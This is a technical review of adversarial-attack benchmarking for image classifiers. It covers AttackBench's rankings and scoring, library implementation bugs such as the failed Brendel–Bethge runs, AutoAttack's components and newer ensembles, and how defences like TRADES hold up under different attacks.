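AttackBench covers 20 attacks, many in several versions, because libraries such as Foolbox, AdvLib and ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) each have their own code for the same method. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations from six libraries and from the designers of the attacks.

Cinà and colleagues used the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Of the five CIFAR-10 models, one has no defence, one has a provable defence and two were adversarially trained in different ways. The fifth, k-winners-take-all, masks its gradients by passing on only the strongest signals in each layer. The four ImageNet models are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. To save time, they ran only 35 implementations on ImageNet, leaving out some that had done badly on CIFAR-10. All attacks were untargeted.

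Each implementation may use up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward passes (which give the output) and backward passes (which give the gradient) equally. An ordinary gradient step needs one of each, so the budget allows about 1,000 steps. Once an attack has used its budget, the benchmark returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The benchmark also saves the smallest successful perturbation of each run, because some implementations return their last image instead of their best.

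AttackBench runs fixed-budget attacks such as PGD ten times to find the smallest perturbation limit at which they succeed. For L∞, it starts at 1/255 and doubles the limit until the attack succeeds or, if the first run succeeds, halves it until the attack fails. It then uses binary search between the last two limits. If an image needs a perturbation of 5/255, the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, and the six remaining runs narrow the range to about 0.06/255. Each run gets about 200 passes.

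Cinà and colleagues clearly changed the number of steps but otherwise left the attacks at their default settings. For example, Foolbox runs DDN for 100 steps by default, but they ran it for about 1,000. They also shortened the Carlini & Wagner attack, whose default of 10,000 steps would have exceeded the budget.

### Scoring against the best known result

For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest perturbation that any of the implementations found. Together these distances give the best known curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, and the benchmark scores each attack by how close its own curve comes. Let $\rho$ be the model's accuracy on clean images and $\varepsilon_0$ the perturbation size at which the best known curve reaches zero. With $A$ for the area under an attack's curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, and $A^*$ for the area under the best known curve, the attack's local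 optimality is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Suppose the clean accuracy is 0.9, the range is 1.0, and the areas are 0.5 for the attack and 0.4 for the best known result. Then the attack's local optimality is (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.8. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within the range scores 0. Global optimality is the average of the local scores over all models for the same data set.

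Each image on which the attack succeeds at distance $d$ adds $\varepsilon_0 - d$ to the numerator of the formula, and a failure adds nothing. The score therefore depends on $\varepsilon_0$, the distance of the single hardest image. Suppose the best known distance is 0.1 for almost every image, and an attack needs perturbations twice as large. It scores 67% if the hardest image has a distance of 0.4, but 89% if the hardest has a distance of 1.0. A gap of a few points can thus correspond to a large difference in perturbation size, and scores on different models are hard to compare.

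### The leading attacks

The table gives the five best attacks for each distance, with their global optimality in percent. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Targeted APGD runs APGD against several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. BIM is the iterated fast gradient method. PDGD and PDPGD are two related minimum-norm attacks.

| Place | L2, CIFAR-10 | L2, ImageNet | L∞, CIFAR-10 | L∞, ImageNet |
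|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDN, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 | Targeted APGD, 97.6 | Targeted APGD, 99.2 |
| 2 | APGD, 92.9 | Targeted APGD, 98.1 | APGD, 97.5 | PDPGD, 98.2 |
| 3 | Targeted APGD, 92.2 | BIM, 97.3 | BIM, 94.6 | FMN, 98.2 |
| 4 | PDGD, 91.7 | FMN, 97.1 | PGD, 93.2 | BIM, 98.0 |
| 5 | FMN, 90.8 | APGD, 95.9 | PDPGD, 90.8 | APGD, 97.0 |

The top attacks score similarly, and fixed-budget attacks do about as well as minimum-norm attacks once a search over perturbation limits is added. DDN's ranking should be read with a little caution because its designer, Rony, is one of the benchmark's two lead authors. Members of the team also developed FMN. The test conditions don't obviously favour either attack, and anyone can rerun the code.

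DDN and APGD have the same average score on CIFAR-10, but their scores differ on individual models. The next table gives their L2 scores on each model, along with those of the Brendel–Bethge attack and FAB, which repeatedly projects the image onto a flat approximation of the boundary.

| CIFAR-10 model | DDN | APGD | FAB | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.9 | 96.9 | 26.5 |
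| Provable defence | 88.7 | 81.1 | 86.1 | 40.9 |
| Adversarially trained (confidence-calibrated) | 97.9 | 96.6 | 97.4 | 78.5 |
| Masked gradients (k-winners-take-all) | 83.2 | 92.8 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Adversarially trained (augmented data) | 96.6 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 4.3 |

DDN does better than APGD on the provable defence but worse on the model with masked gradients, so a tester who suspects masking should probably prefer APGD. FAB nearly matches both on four models but does far worse on the masked one. It fools that model on 98% of images, but with perturbations far larger than necessary. DeepFool has the same problem on that model, with a success rate of 100% and a score of 0.9.

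The likely reason is that both attacks calculate step length from the size of the gradient. If the true class leads by 2 and the lead falls by 1 per unit of distance, the boundary appears to be 2 away. If masking makes the gradient look a hundred times smaller, the boundary appears to be 200 away and the attack overshoots. DDN and APGD don't use the gradient's size. Cinà and colleagues point out that the same is true of nearly all the leading attacks, and that none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size. FAB's result also counts against the idea that an attack resists masking simply because it works near the boundary.

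### Why the Brendel–Bethge attack did so badly

Foolbox's version of the attack, which its documentation calls the reference implementation, succeeded on only 38.3% of CIFAR-10 images for L2 and had a global optimality of 30.9%. Because this success rate is measured with no limit on perturbation size, any attack should be able to reach 100%, if necessary by replacing the image with a completely different one. Cinà and colleagues treat a lower rate as a sign that something went wrong in applying the attack.

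It averaged 624 forward passes but only 36 backward passes, which is odd for an attack that needs a gradient at every step. The results for individual models explain these averages.

| CIFAR-10 model | Images misclassified without an attack | Images misclassified after the attack | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.2% | 5.4% | 0 |
| Provable defence | 61.0% | 61.1% | 0 |
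| Adversarially trained (confidence-calibrated) | 10.1% | 81.6% | 178 |
| Masked gradients | 34.5% | 34.6% | 0 |
| Adversarially trained (augmented data) | 7.6% | 8.6% | 2 |

On four of the five models, the attack used its passes searching for a starting point and then stopped. It computed almost no gradients and found adversarial examples for almost none of the images that the model had classified correctly.

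According to *brendel bethge attack*, a collection of example code for the attack, the software looks for a misclassified starting image by adding random noise unless the user supplies something better. If the noise doesn't produce one, the attack fails. Cinà and colleagues found that the original implementation crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point. They ran CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, so one image without a starting point could have made the attack fail on all 128.

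Starts can easily be missing. A network may classify almost all random noise as one class, such as "bird", and then noise can't provide a start for real pictures of birds. With ten equally common classes, a random batch of 128 has about a one in 700,000 chance of containing no birds, so nearly every batch would crash, as seems to have happened on the four models.

The recommended starting points in the example code are real images of other classes, and Foolbox has a function that picks them from a data set. Brendel and colleagues used such starting points in their 2019 tests. The failure therefore comes from the default starting point and from how the code handles a missing one. Needing a starting image other than the original is a weakness of the method, since DDN and APGD can begin at the original, but it's a small one for a tester who has a data set.

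The attack's results on the one model where it ran give some idea of how well it works under this budget. The model classifies 89.9% of clean images correctly. The attack fooled it on about 80% of those and scored 78.5%. An attack that failed on a random fifth of the images but was otherwise perfect would score about 80% under the formula. For L∞, the attack fooled the model on 91% of the correctly classified images and scored 90.7%. These scores suggest that when the attack found a starting point, its perturbations were within a percent or two of the best known result, as good as those of the leading attacks.

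That estimate may be too generous, because the benchmark doesn't always score failures as zero. The TorchAttacks library's version of APGD stopped after a single forward pass, so it can't have changed any image, yet it scored 66.2% for L2 on the undefended model. Its scores on the five models under L2 and L∞ all lie between 56% and 71%. A straight line from clean accuracy down to zero at $\varepsilon_0$ would give a score of at least 50%, so perhaps the software draws such a line when it has no successes to plot. If the Brendel–Bethge attack's failures were scored similarly, its scores on the images where it ran would be about 83% for L2 and 94% for L∞, which are still respectable but below those of the leading attacks.

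The same quirk makes the bottom of the ranking unreliable. By the published formula, the attack's global L2 score should have been about 16% instead of 30.9%, because it had almost no effect on four models. ART's version of the attack, which for L∞ made at most five backward passes per image on any model, averages 36% on the five models, higher than the 32% for Foolbox's version. The top of the ranking should be reliable, because the leading attacks succeeded on at least 99% of images.

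Failed starts may not fully explain the Brendel–Bethge attack's low score. Cinà and colleagues also list the five best L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 when each image runs in its own batch, so that a crash affects only one image. The Brendel–Bethge attack is not among them, and the lowest of the five scored 93.6%. But if the classifier always assigns noise to the same one of the ten classes, a tenth of the images would still have no starting point. That alone would limit the attack's score to about 90%, too low for the top five.

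The poor CIFAR-10 result is probably also why AttackBench did not test the attack on ImageNet. The attack had looked most useful on that data set in 2019, when it had its largest L∞ lead over PGD on an undefended network.

### The same attack in different libraries

The Brendel–Bethge attack is an extreme case of a common problem. The table compares pairs of implementations by global optimality, in percent.

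| Attack | Distance and data set | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | L1, CIFAR-10 | Original code, 90.9 | ART, 25.6 |
| BIM | L2, CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 88.3 | ART, 22.6 |
| FMN | L2, CIFAR-10 | AdvLib, 90.8 | Foolbox, 53.9 |
| DDN | L2, CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 92.9 | AdvLib with rounding, 88.5 |
| APGD | L2, ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9 | Original code, 36.2 |

In AttackBench, the five best L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 are only 2.1 points apart, while two implementations of BIM differ by 66 points. The choice of library can therefore matter more than the choice of attack. No library is reliable for every attack. Foolbox, for example, has one of the best implementations of DDN and one of the worst of FMN. Even the code released by an attack's designers can score far below other implementations.

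Some of these gaps have causes other than bugs. Cinà and colleagues attribute the L1 result for APGD to the number of random starts, which is 5 in ART and 1 in the original code. With 200 passes per start, two failed runs in ART could use up the whole budget before the search tries smaller limits. Without a budget, more starts would make the attack stronger. The original entry is also a version of APGD designed for L1, whereas ART's appears to be the general one, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between algorithms.

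For the ImageNet gap, AttackBench points out that the original code used the standard loss, while AdvLib used a loss based on differences between raw scores. This can't be the full explanation, because the original code did slightly better than AdvLib on CIFAR-10 for both L2 and L∞. The DDN gap comes from rounding to whole brightness levels. AdvLib's version rounds by default, which would have put it below fifth place, although its perturbations, unlike those of the unrounded version, would be preserved when the image is saved.

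Other problems are coding errors. Foolbox's L0 version of FMN crashes during one of its steps, and the TorchAttacks version of DeepFool fails on a batch if one label is out of range. Some versions of FAB and Carlini & Wagner compute two gradients when one would be enough, so they can take fewer steps within the budget.

In published comparisons, errors like these can make a new attack look better than its predecessors and a defence look more robust than it is. On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor suggest that the state of the art might need to be completely re-evaluated because faulty tests may have inflated published results. They haven't rerun those comparisons, so nobody knows how many would change. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) extend the warning to certification, since the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and a weak test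 could pass a vulnerable one. A tester can avoid many of these errors by checking that the attack succeeds on every image when the perturbation has no limit, a check the Brendel–Bethge attack would have failed.

### Limits of the ranking

AttackBench includes no decision-based attacks, which use only the model's predicted labels, although Cinà and colleagues plan to add attacks that don't use gradients. It therefore can't show whether a decision-based attack would do better than APGD on the model with masked gradients, where one would most expect it to. It also includes no targeted attacks, and results from the 2018 challenge suggest that these could rank quite differently.

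Default settings are a fair test of the results a user without time to tune an attack would get. They are a weaker test of what a method can do, especially one that needs suitable starting images. AttackBench adjusted the Carlini & Wagner attack so that it could run within the budget, and a similar exception for the Brendel–Bethge attack's starting images would have been reasonable.

The best known result depends on which attacks were included. If a new attack lowered the best known area in the earlier example from 0.4 to 0.3, the old attack's score would fall from 0.80 to 0.67 without the old attack performing any differently. The best known result also uses far more computation than any single attack. For L2 on CIFAR-10, it combines 42 implementations with up to 2,000 passes each, or up to 84,000 passes per image, so an attack can score below 100% because it has fewer passes.

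Researchers can add new attacks to the benchmark's online leaderboard without rerunning the old ones. *AttackBenchLib* (Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues), a later software package for running the same tests, also includes SuperDeepFool, which the 2025 ranking doesn't cover, but lists it without a score. The package supports both Foolbox's and ART's versions of the Brendel–Bethge attack. The most useful new leaderboard entry for that attack would be a run on all nine models with real images as starting points.

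## Running different attacks and keeping the strongest result

In AttackBench, no single attack was best on every model, so testers often run several. An attack ensemble tries each attack on the same image and counts the model as fooled if any attack succeeds. This is the loosest way to combine gradient-based attacks with others, because the attacks exchange no information. The 2018 challenge similarly scored its models by the smallest perturbation that any of five attacks found.

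An attack's strength alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to an ensemble. Suppose that, out of ten images, attack A fools images 1 to 5 and attack B fools images 4 to 8. Each leaves a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they fool images 1 to 8 and leave 20%. If B had fooled the same images as A, adding it would not have lowered accuracy further. A third attack that fools only image 9 leaves 90% on its own, but adding it to A and B would lower robust accuracy to 10%.

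### The parts of AutoAttack

The best-known ensemble is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models.

| Part | What it uses | What it looks for | Work per image |
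|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with the cross-entropy loss | Gradients | Any error within the limit | One run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | Gradients | A chosen wrong class within the limit | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) | Gradients | The smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen class | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Class scores | Any error within the limit | Up to 5,000 queries |

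None of the four attacks is decision-based. FAB searches for the decision boundary but uses gradients to approximate it, so it is itself a combined attack. Square uses no gradients, but it requires the class scores, not just the label.

An image that survives all four parts takes about 9,700 forward and backward passes through the model, more than half of them Square's queries. The average is lower because the parts run in sequence, and images that fool the model early seem to skip the later parts. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured 7,566 passes per image on a model with a robust accuracy of 77.1%, and 192 on one with a robust accuracy of zero.

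### APGD's step sizes and losses

Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout, and the best size varies from model to model. APGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit and shortens them as it goes. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
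2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

Whenever APGD halves its step size, it continues from the best image found so far. With a limit of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255, and APGD halves it if fewer than 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. If it halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the final size is about 0.06/255. The long early steps explore the permitted region, and the shorter later ones refine the best image. APGD also uses momentum, combining three quarters of each new step with a quarter of the previous movement.

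One version of APGD maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish, as it did with defensive distillation. The other version avoids this with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" means the raw class scores. If $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score, $y$ the true class and $t$ the target class, the targeted version of the loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

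Say the four highest scores are 12, 9, 4 and 2, the true class is first and the attack targets the second. The loss is −(12 − 9)/(12 − 3), or −1/3, where the 3 is the average of 4 and 2. If the defender multiplies every score by 100, the loss is still −1/3, so scaling the scores can't hide the gradient.

The loss seems to matter more than the step-size rule. Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, using the untargeted form of DLR. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under PGD at its best fixed setting and 54.0% under APGD. With DLR, the averages were 50.5% and 48.5%. The step-size rule lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.0 points, and the new loss lowered it by 4.3 to 5.5 points.

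Even that small advantage is now in dispute. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that PGD with a fixed step size often matches or beats APGD, and takes much less computation if it stops when it detects a cycle. The comparison uses only the cross-entropy loss, so it doesn't apply directly to AutoAttack's targeted version of APGD.

### One iteration of FAB

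Croce and Hein (2019) had described FAB a year earlier in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. It is a minimum-norm attack that starts at the original image. In AutoAttack, each run aims at one wrong class and repeats these steps:

1. At the current image, compute the true class's lead over the target class and the gradient of that lead. Use them to approximate the boundary between the two classes by a flat surface.
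2. Find the point on this surface nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original, keeping every pixel value in its legal range.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, and slightly past the surface. The weight on the original's point is the current image's distance from the surface divided by the sum of the two distances, up to a maximum.
4. If the model misclassifies the new image, save it if it is the closest so far. Then move a tenth of the way back towards the original.

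In the two-pixel example, the original is at (0, 0) and the boundary is the line $x + 2y = 5$. If the boundary were flat, FAB would find the nearest point, (1, 2), in its first iteration. Suppose instead that the boundary curves elsewhere and earlier steps have taken the attack to (4, 0), where the linear approximation is this same line. The point on the line nearest the current image is (4.2, 0.4), at a distance of 0.45, and the point nearest the original is (1, 2), at a distance of 2.24. These distances would give the original's point a weight of 0.17. If the weight is capped at 0.1, a value that Croce and Hein used in one of their tests, the weighted average of the two points is (3.88, 0.56).

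That point is 3.92 from the original, whereas moving straight to the line would have ended 4.22 away. Ignoring the small overshoot, the attack then steps back to (3.49, 0.50), on the correct side of the line, and its next iteration reaches the boundary 3.46 from the original. The pull towards the original and the backward steps keep shortening the perturbation. DeepFool has neither, so it stops near the first part of the boundary it finds.

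Unlike the original Boundary Attack and the Brendel–Bethge attack, FAB doesn't need a distant, already misclassified image to start from, so it can't fail in the way that ruined the Brendel–Bethge attack's results in AttackBench. But its first step relies on the gradient at the original image, where the output of a model with masked gradients may be flat.

FAB handles masking well when a defender multiplies all the scores by 100, because the lead and its gradient both grow a hundredfold and the estimated distance to the boundary stays the same. But if the defence shrinks only the gradient, FAB overshoots, as it probably did on AttackBench's masked model.

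AutoAttack uses the targeted version of FAB to save computation. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, or a thousand per step on ImageNet. The targeted version avoids this by attacking only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. In Croce and Hein's tests, it also found lower robust accuracy on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models, but it was weaker than the untargeted version on eight of nine MNIST models.

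### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack designed to avoid being misled by masked gradients. Under an L∞ limit, the attack first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour value in a stripe up or down by the full limit. It then picks a square at a random position and resets the perturbation inside it, again to plus or minus the full limit for each colour. The attack keeps the change if it narrows the true class's lead and discards it otherwise.

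The squares shrink as the search goes on. With AutoAttack's settings, they go from 29 pixels across to 4 on a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because they suit the small filters that convolutional networks slide across an image. Squares also leave far fewer possibilities to search than changing each pixel independently. Smooth noise and coarse grids helped the label-only attacks of 2018 in the same way.

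Square otherwise works differently from the Boundary Attack. It keeps its perturbation at the maximum permitted size and doesn't try to shrink it or follow the decision boundary. Every query also provides useful information, because the scores usually change a little even when the label doesn't.

### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them published in 2019 and 2020. On 48 of the 49 models without a random component, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had claimed. The gap was more than 10 points on 13 models and more than 30 on eight. In the worst case, an MNIST model with a claimed robust accuracy of 64.25% turned out to have 0%. On the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was only 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which had taken 180 restarts of PGD. Some claims were based on only part of the test set,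 so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

The table shows robust accuracy in percent for five of these models, under each part alone and under all four together.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
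| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-10, level-set training | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| MNIST, Mądry's adversarial training | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |

Targeted APGD was the most reliable attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, whereas FAB was up to 59 points behind, Square up to 70 and cross-entropy APGD up to 89. Cross-entropy APGD fooled the level-set model on fewer than 2% of the images, because nearly all of the loss's gradient had rounded to zero.

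If targeted APGD alone leaves 44.3% and the whole ensemble leaves 44.0%, the other three attacks together added at most 0.3 points. The gap was no larger than 0.3 points on 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, and between 0.6 and 4.3 points on the other six. All six had claims that were more than 20 points too high. The extra attacks therefore helped most on models that were much weaker than claimed, which are the ones a tester most needs to catch.

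Square gave the best result of any attack in the ensemble on all nine MNIST models, and it was the only one that did very well against k-winners-take-all. FAB didn't fool that model on any extra images. Square may have lowered the ensemble's result there by up to 13.8 points, depending on how many of its successes the two versions of APGD also found. The ensemble's figure of 18.5% accuracy under attack was still too high, because when Croce and Hein gave Square twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

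Nine further tests on defences with a random component used the ensemble without FAB. FAB returns images that sit almost exactly on the decision boundary, so a slight random change in the model can make the classification correct again. Under the remaining attacks, robust accuracy averaged over repeated runs was more than 10 percentage points below the claimed figure in seven of the nine tests.

### Whether FAB and Square still add anything

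Papers from 2025 and 2026 often report each attack's result separately, and FAB and Square usually look weak. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) found that Square was weaker than FAB and both versions of APGD. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) tested a classifier that also learns to generate images. Its robust accuracy was about 65% under APGD with either loss, 70.7% under Square and 90.5% under FAB. FAB had also performed poorly on older models of this kind in 2020.

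A weak attack might still succeed on an image where the others fail, as with image 9 in the opening example. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a face recogniser still classified 0.9% of images correctly after either version of APGD alone, 16.9% after FAB and 88.8% after Square, but none after all four attacks were combined. FAB and Square might have succeeded on the last few images, or each version of APGD might have succeeded where the other failed. The combination gained only about nine images out of 1,024 over either version of APGD alone.

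*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much dropping FAB changes measured robust accuracy. It left FAB out as too weak to threaten its models, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. Its robust accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench. All three shortcuts contributed to the gap, so FAB probably accounts for less than half a point, although the smaller sample makes this estimate uncertain.

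*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) most directly measures how much FAB and Square add to a gradient attack. It replaces APGD in the ensemble with its own gradient attack, also called SDM, and reports that attack's success rate with and without the other two on eight adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Attack | Average success rate over eight models |
|---|---|
| APGD | 61.5% |
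| SDM | 65.8% |
| AutoAttack | 66.1% |
| SDM with FAB and Square | 66.5% |

If SDM ran with the same settings in both cases, FAB and Square together added 0.7 points on average, and between 0.2 and 0.9 on individual models. The comparison doesn't show how much of that came from each. All eight models had adversarial training, which rarely masks gradients when done properly, so the comparison leaves out the models on which Square helped most in 2020.

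### Cheaper and stronger alternatives

SDM's advantage comes from its loss. Cross-entropy loss increases as the true class becomes less probable, but an attack succeeds only if another class becomes more probable than the true one. In an example from Liu, Hu and colleagues, PGD reduced the true class to 30.2% and still failed, because the most probable other class reached only 20.2%. Another perturbation of the same image had a lower cross-entropy loss, since it left the true class at 34.7%, but it succeeded because another class reached 57.5%.

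SDM first lowers the probability of the true class, then runs several stages that lower the probabilities of the other classes so that what remains concentrates on the most likely wrong class. Its average success rate was 0.25 percentage points below AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the compute. On a large ImageNet transformer, AutoAttack succeeded on 70.5% of images in 112 hours, and SDM succeeded on 70.3% in about three hours. SDM's lead over APGD alone is much larger, but mostly on models where AutoAttack also did far better than APGD. Much of that lead is therefore probably due to a weak loss function in the version of APGD tested.

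*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) claims that PMA+, an ensemble of attacks with full access to the model, is faster and more effective than AutoAttack. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites LAFEAT, an attack that uses a network's internal signals as well as its output, as evidence that a single attack can beat an ensemble.

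Scionis and colleagues build ensembles from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, which includes DDN, FMN and a minimum-norm version of APGD, but not FAB or Square. A program starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack improves the combined result most per pass, until it has used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others.

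DDN shared first place for L2 on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench, but none of the L2 ensembles included it, evidently because the other attacks together did well on nearly all the same images.

The next table compares the largest ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test models, at AutoAttack's usual perturbation limits.

| Distance | Models on which the new ensemble did at least as well | Average difference in robust accuracy |
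|---|---|---|
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower (stronger attack) |
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower (stronger attack) |
| L∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher (weaker attack) |

Under L2, even the ensemble with 4,000 passes did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models. Under L∞, the distance that most adversarial training uses, AutoAttack was still slightly ahead and never averaged more than 6,700 passes. The new ensembles use minimum-norm attacks, so one run covers every perturbation size, whereas AutoAttack needs a separate run for each limit.

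An ensemble with neither FAB nor Square comes within 0.2 points of AutoAttack under L∞, which again suggests that these two attacks add little on ordinary adversarially trained models. This isn't proof, because the new pool contains other attacks that may succeed on the same images.

### A fixed test for every defence

The main criticism of AutoAttack is that it runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model. A defence may have a weakness that none of its four attacks exploits, so a tester who sees a high robust accuracy can't tell whether the model is strong or the attacks are unsuited to it. Scionis and colleagues make this argument and add that, because the settings are fixed, the tester can't give up some accuracy to reduce computation. They also cite earlier guidelines by Carlini and others that advise testers to adapt their attacks to the defence.

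Croce and Hein had answered much of this in advance. They wrote that they did not consider AutoAttack the ultimate attack and wanted it to become "the minimal test for any new defense". Its settings are fixed, so it gives the same result whoever runs it. They chose this because designers who tuned their own attacks had often overestimated their models' robustness, sometimes while trying to follow those guidelines.

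AutoAttack is a good minimal test, but leaderboards make it easy to mistake it for a final one. A low score is reliable evidence that a model is weak, while a high score is only an upper limit on its robustness. That limit can be loose even with Square in the ensemble. For the k-winners-take-all model, running Square for longer cut the estimate by more than half, and an adapted attack could also have exploited the fact that this defence makes the model's output jump.

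The newer ensembles don't remove the problem. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that theirs contain only gradient-based attacks and so can't properly test defences that mask gradients or include steps without a derivative. PMA+ likewise needs full access to the model. Both save time by leaving out the kind of attack that exposed k-winners-take-all. For a model with ordinary adversarial training, this omission probably raises measured robust accuracy by less than a point, but the tester has to know beforehand that the gradients are reliable.

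A decision-based attack would be a further safeguard, because a defence can distort the scores that Square relies on without moving the decision boundary. AutoAttack, PMA+, the SDM version of AutoAttack and the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues all lack one. Such an attack would need many more queries per image than Square, but a tester could run it on a small sample of the images on which all the other attacks fail.

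## How current defences withstand the different attack families

The three prize-winning models in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge all used some form of adversarial training, and so do the most robust models on public leaderboards today. Many other defences from those years failed once someone tried a different attack.

### TRADES and the other winners of 2018

Petuum-CMU won the model track with TRADES. Zhang and colleagues based it on a simple division of a model's errors under attack. The model may misclassify the unaltered photograph, or it may classify the photograph correctly but have a decision boundary within the attacker's reach. If a model gets 15 of 100 images wrong without an attack, and another 30 lie too close to the boundary, its error rate under attack is 45%. TRADES has a separate term in the loss for each kind of error:

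$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \Big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for image $x$, and $y$ is the true class. The first term of TRADES is the usual loss on the clean image. The second grows with the difference between the model's outputs for the clean image and for the worst altered version of it, so reducing it pushes the decision boundary away from the image. Mądry's adversarial training instead compares the output for the altered image with the true label. Because the second term of TRADES doesn't use the label, it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

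For each training image, TRADES first adds a little random noise, because without it the network's outputs for the original and perturbed images would be identical and the gradient would be zero. It then takes several PGD steps (ten on CIFAR-10) to make the two outputs differ as much as possible. Finally, it updates the network's weights to reduce the whole loss.

The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between the two kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

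| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it further to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.

In the contest, TRADES beat the runner-up, Wilson, by 11.41% in mean L2 distance, though the official score was a median. Wilson used mutual adversarial training, in which several networks train together on adversarial examples made against one another. Rony and Hafemann, in third place, trained on examples from their own attack, DDN. Because DDN searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, many of its examples lie just across the decision boundary, whereas PGD's usually lie at the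 edge of the permitted region.

### The same model under different attacks

The contest's organisers found that the winning models lost most of their advantage over the baselines when attackers had full access. The published CIFAR-10 results for TRADES are more encouraging. The table gives the accuracy of one WideResNet-34-10 network under an L∞ limit of 0.031, just below 8/255. The AutoAttack figure comes from RobustBench and the others from Zhang and colleagues.

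| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.92% |
| L-BFGS, an early minimum-norm attack | 81.58% |
| Carlini & Wagner | 81.24% |
| DeepFool | 61.38% |
| Momentum attack | 57.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |

Testing with Carlini & Wagner alone would have made the network seem almost immune to attack. That attack and L-BFGS usually minimise L2 distance, which probably explains why so few of their perturbations fooled the network within an L∞ limit. PGD gave a much better estimate of robustness. Running it for another 980 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, and AutoAttack lowered it by a further 3.35.

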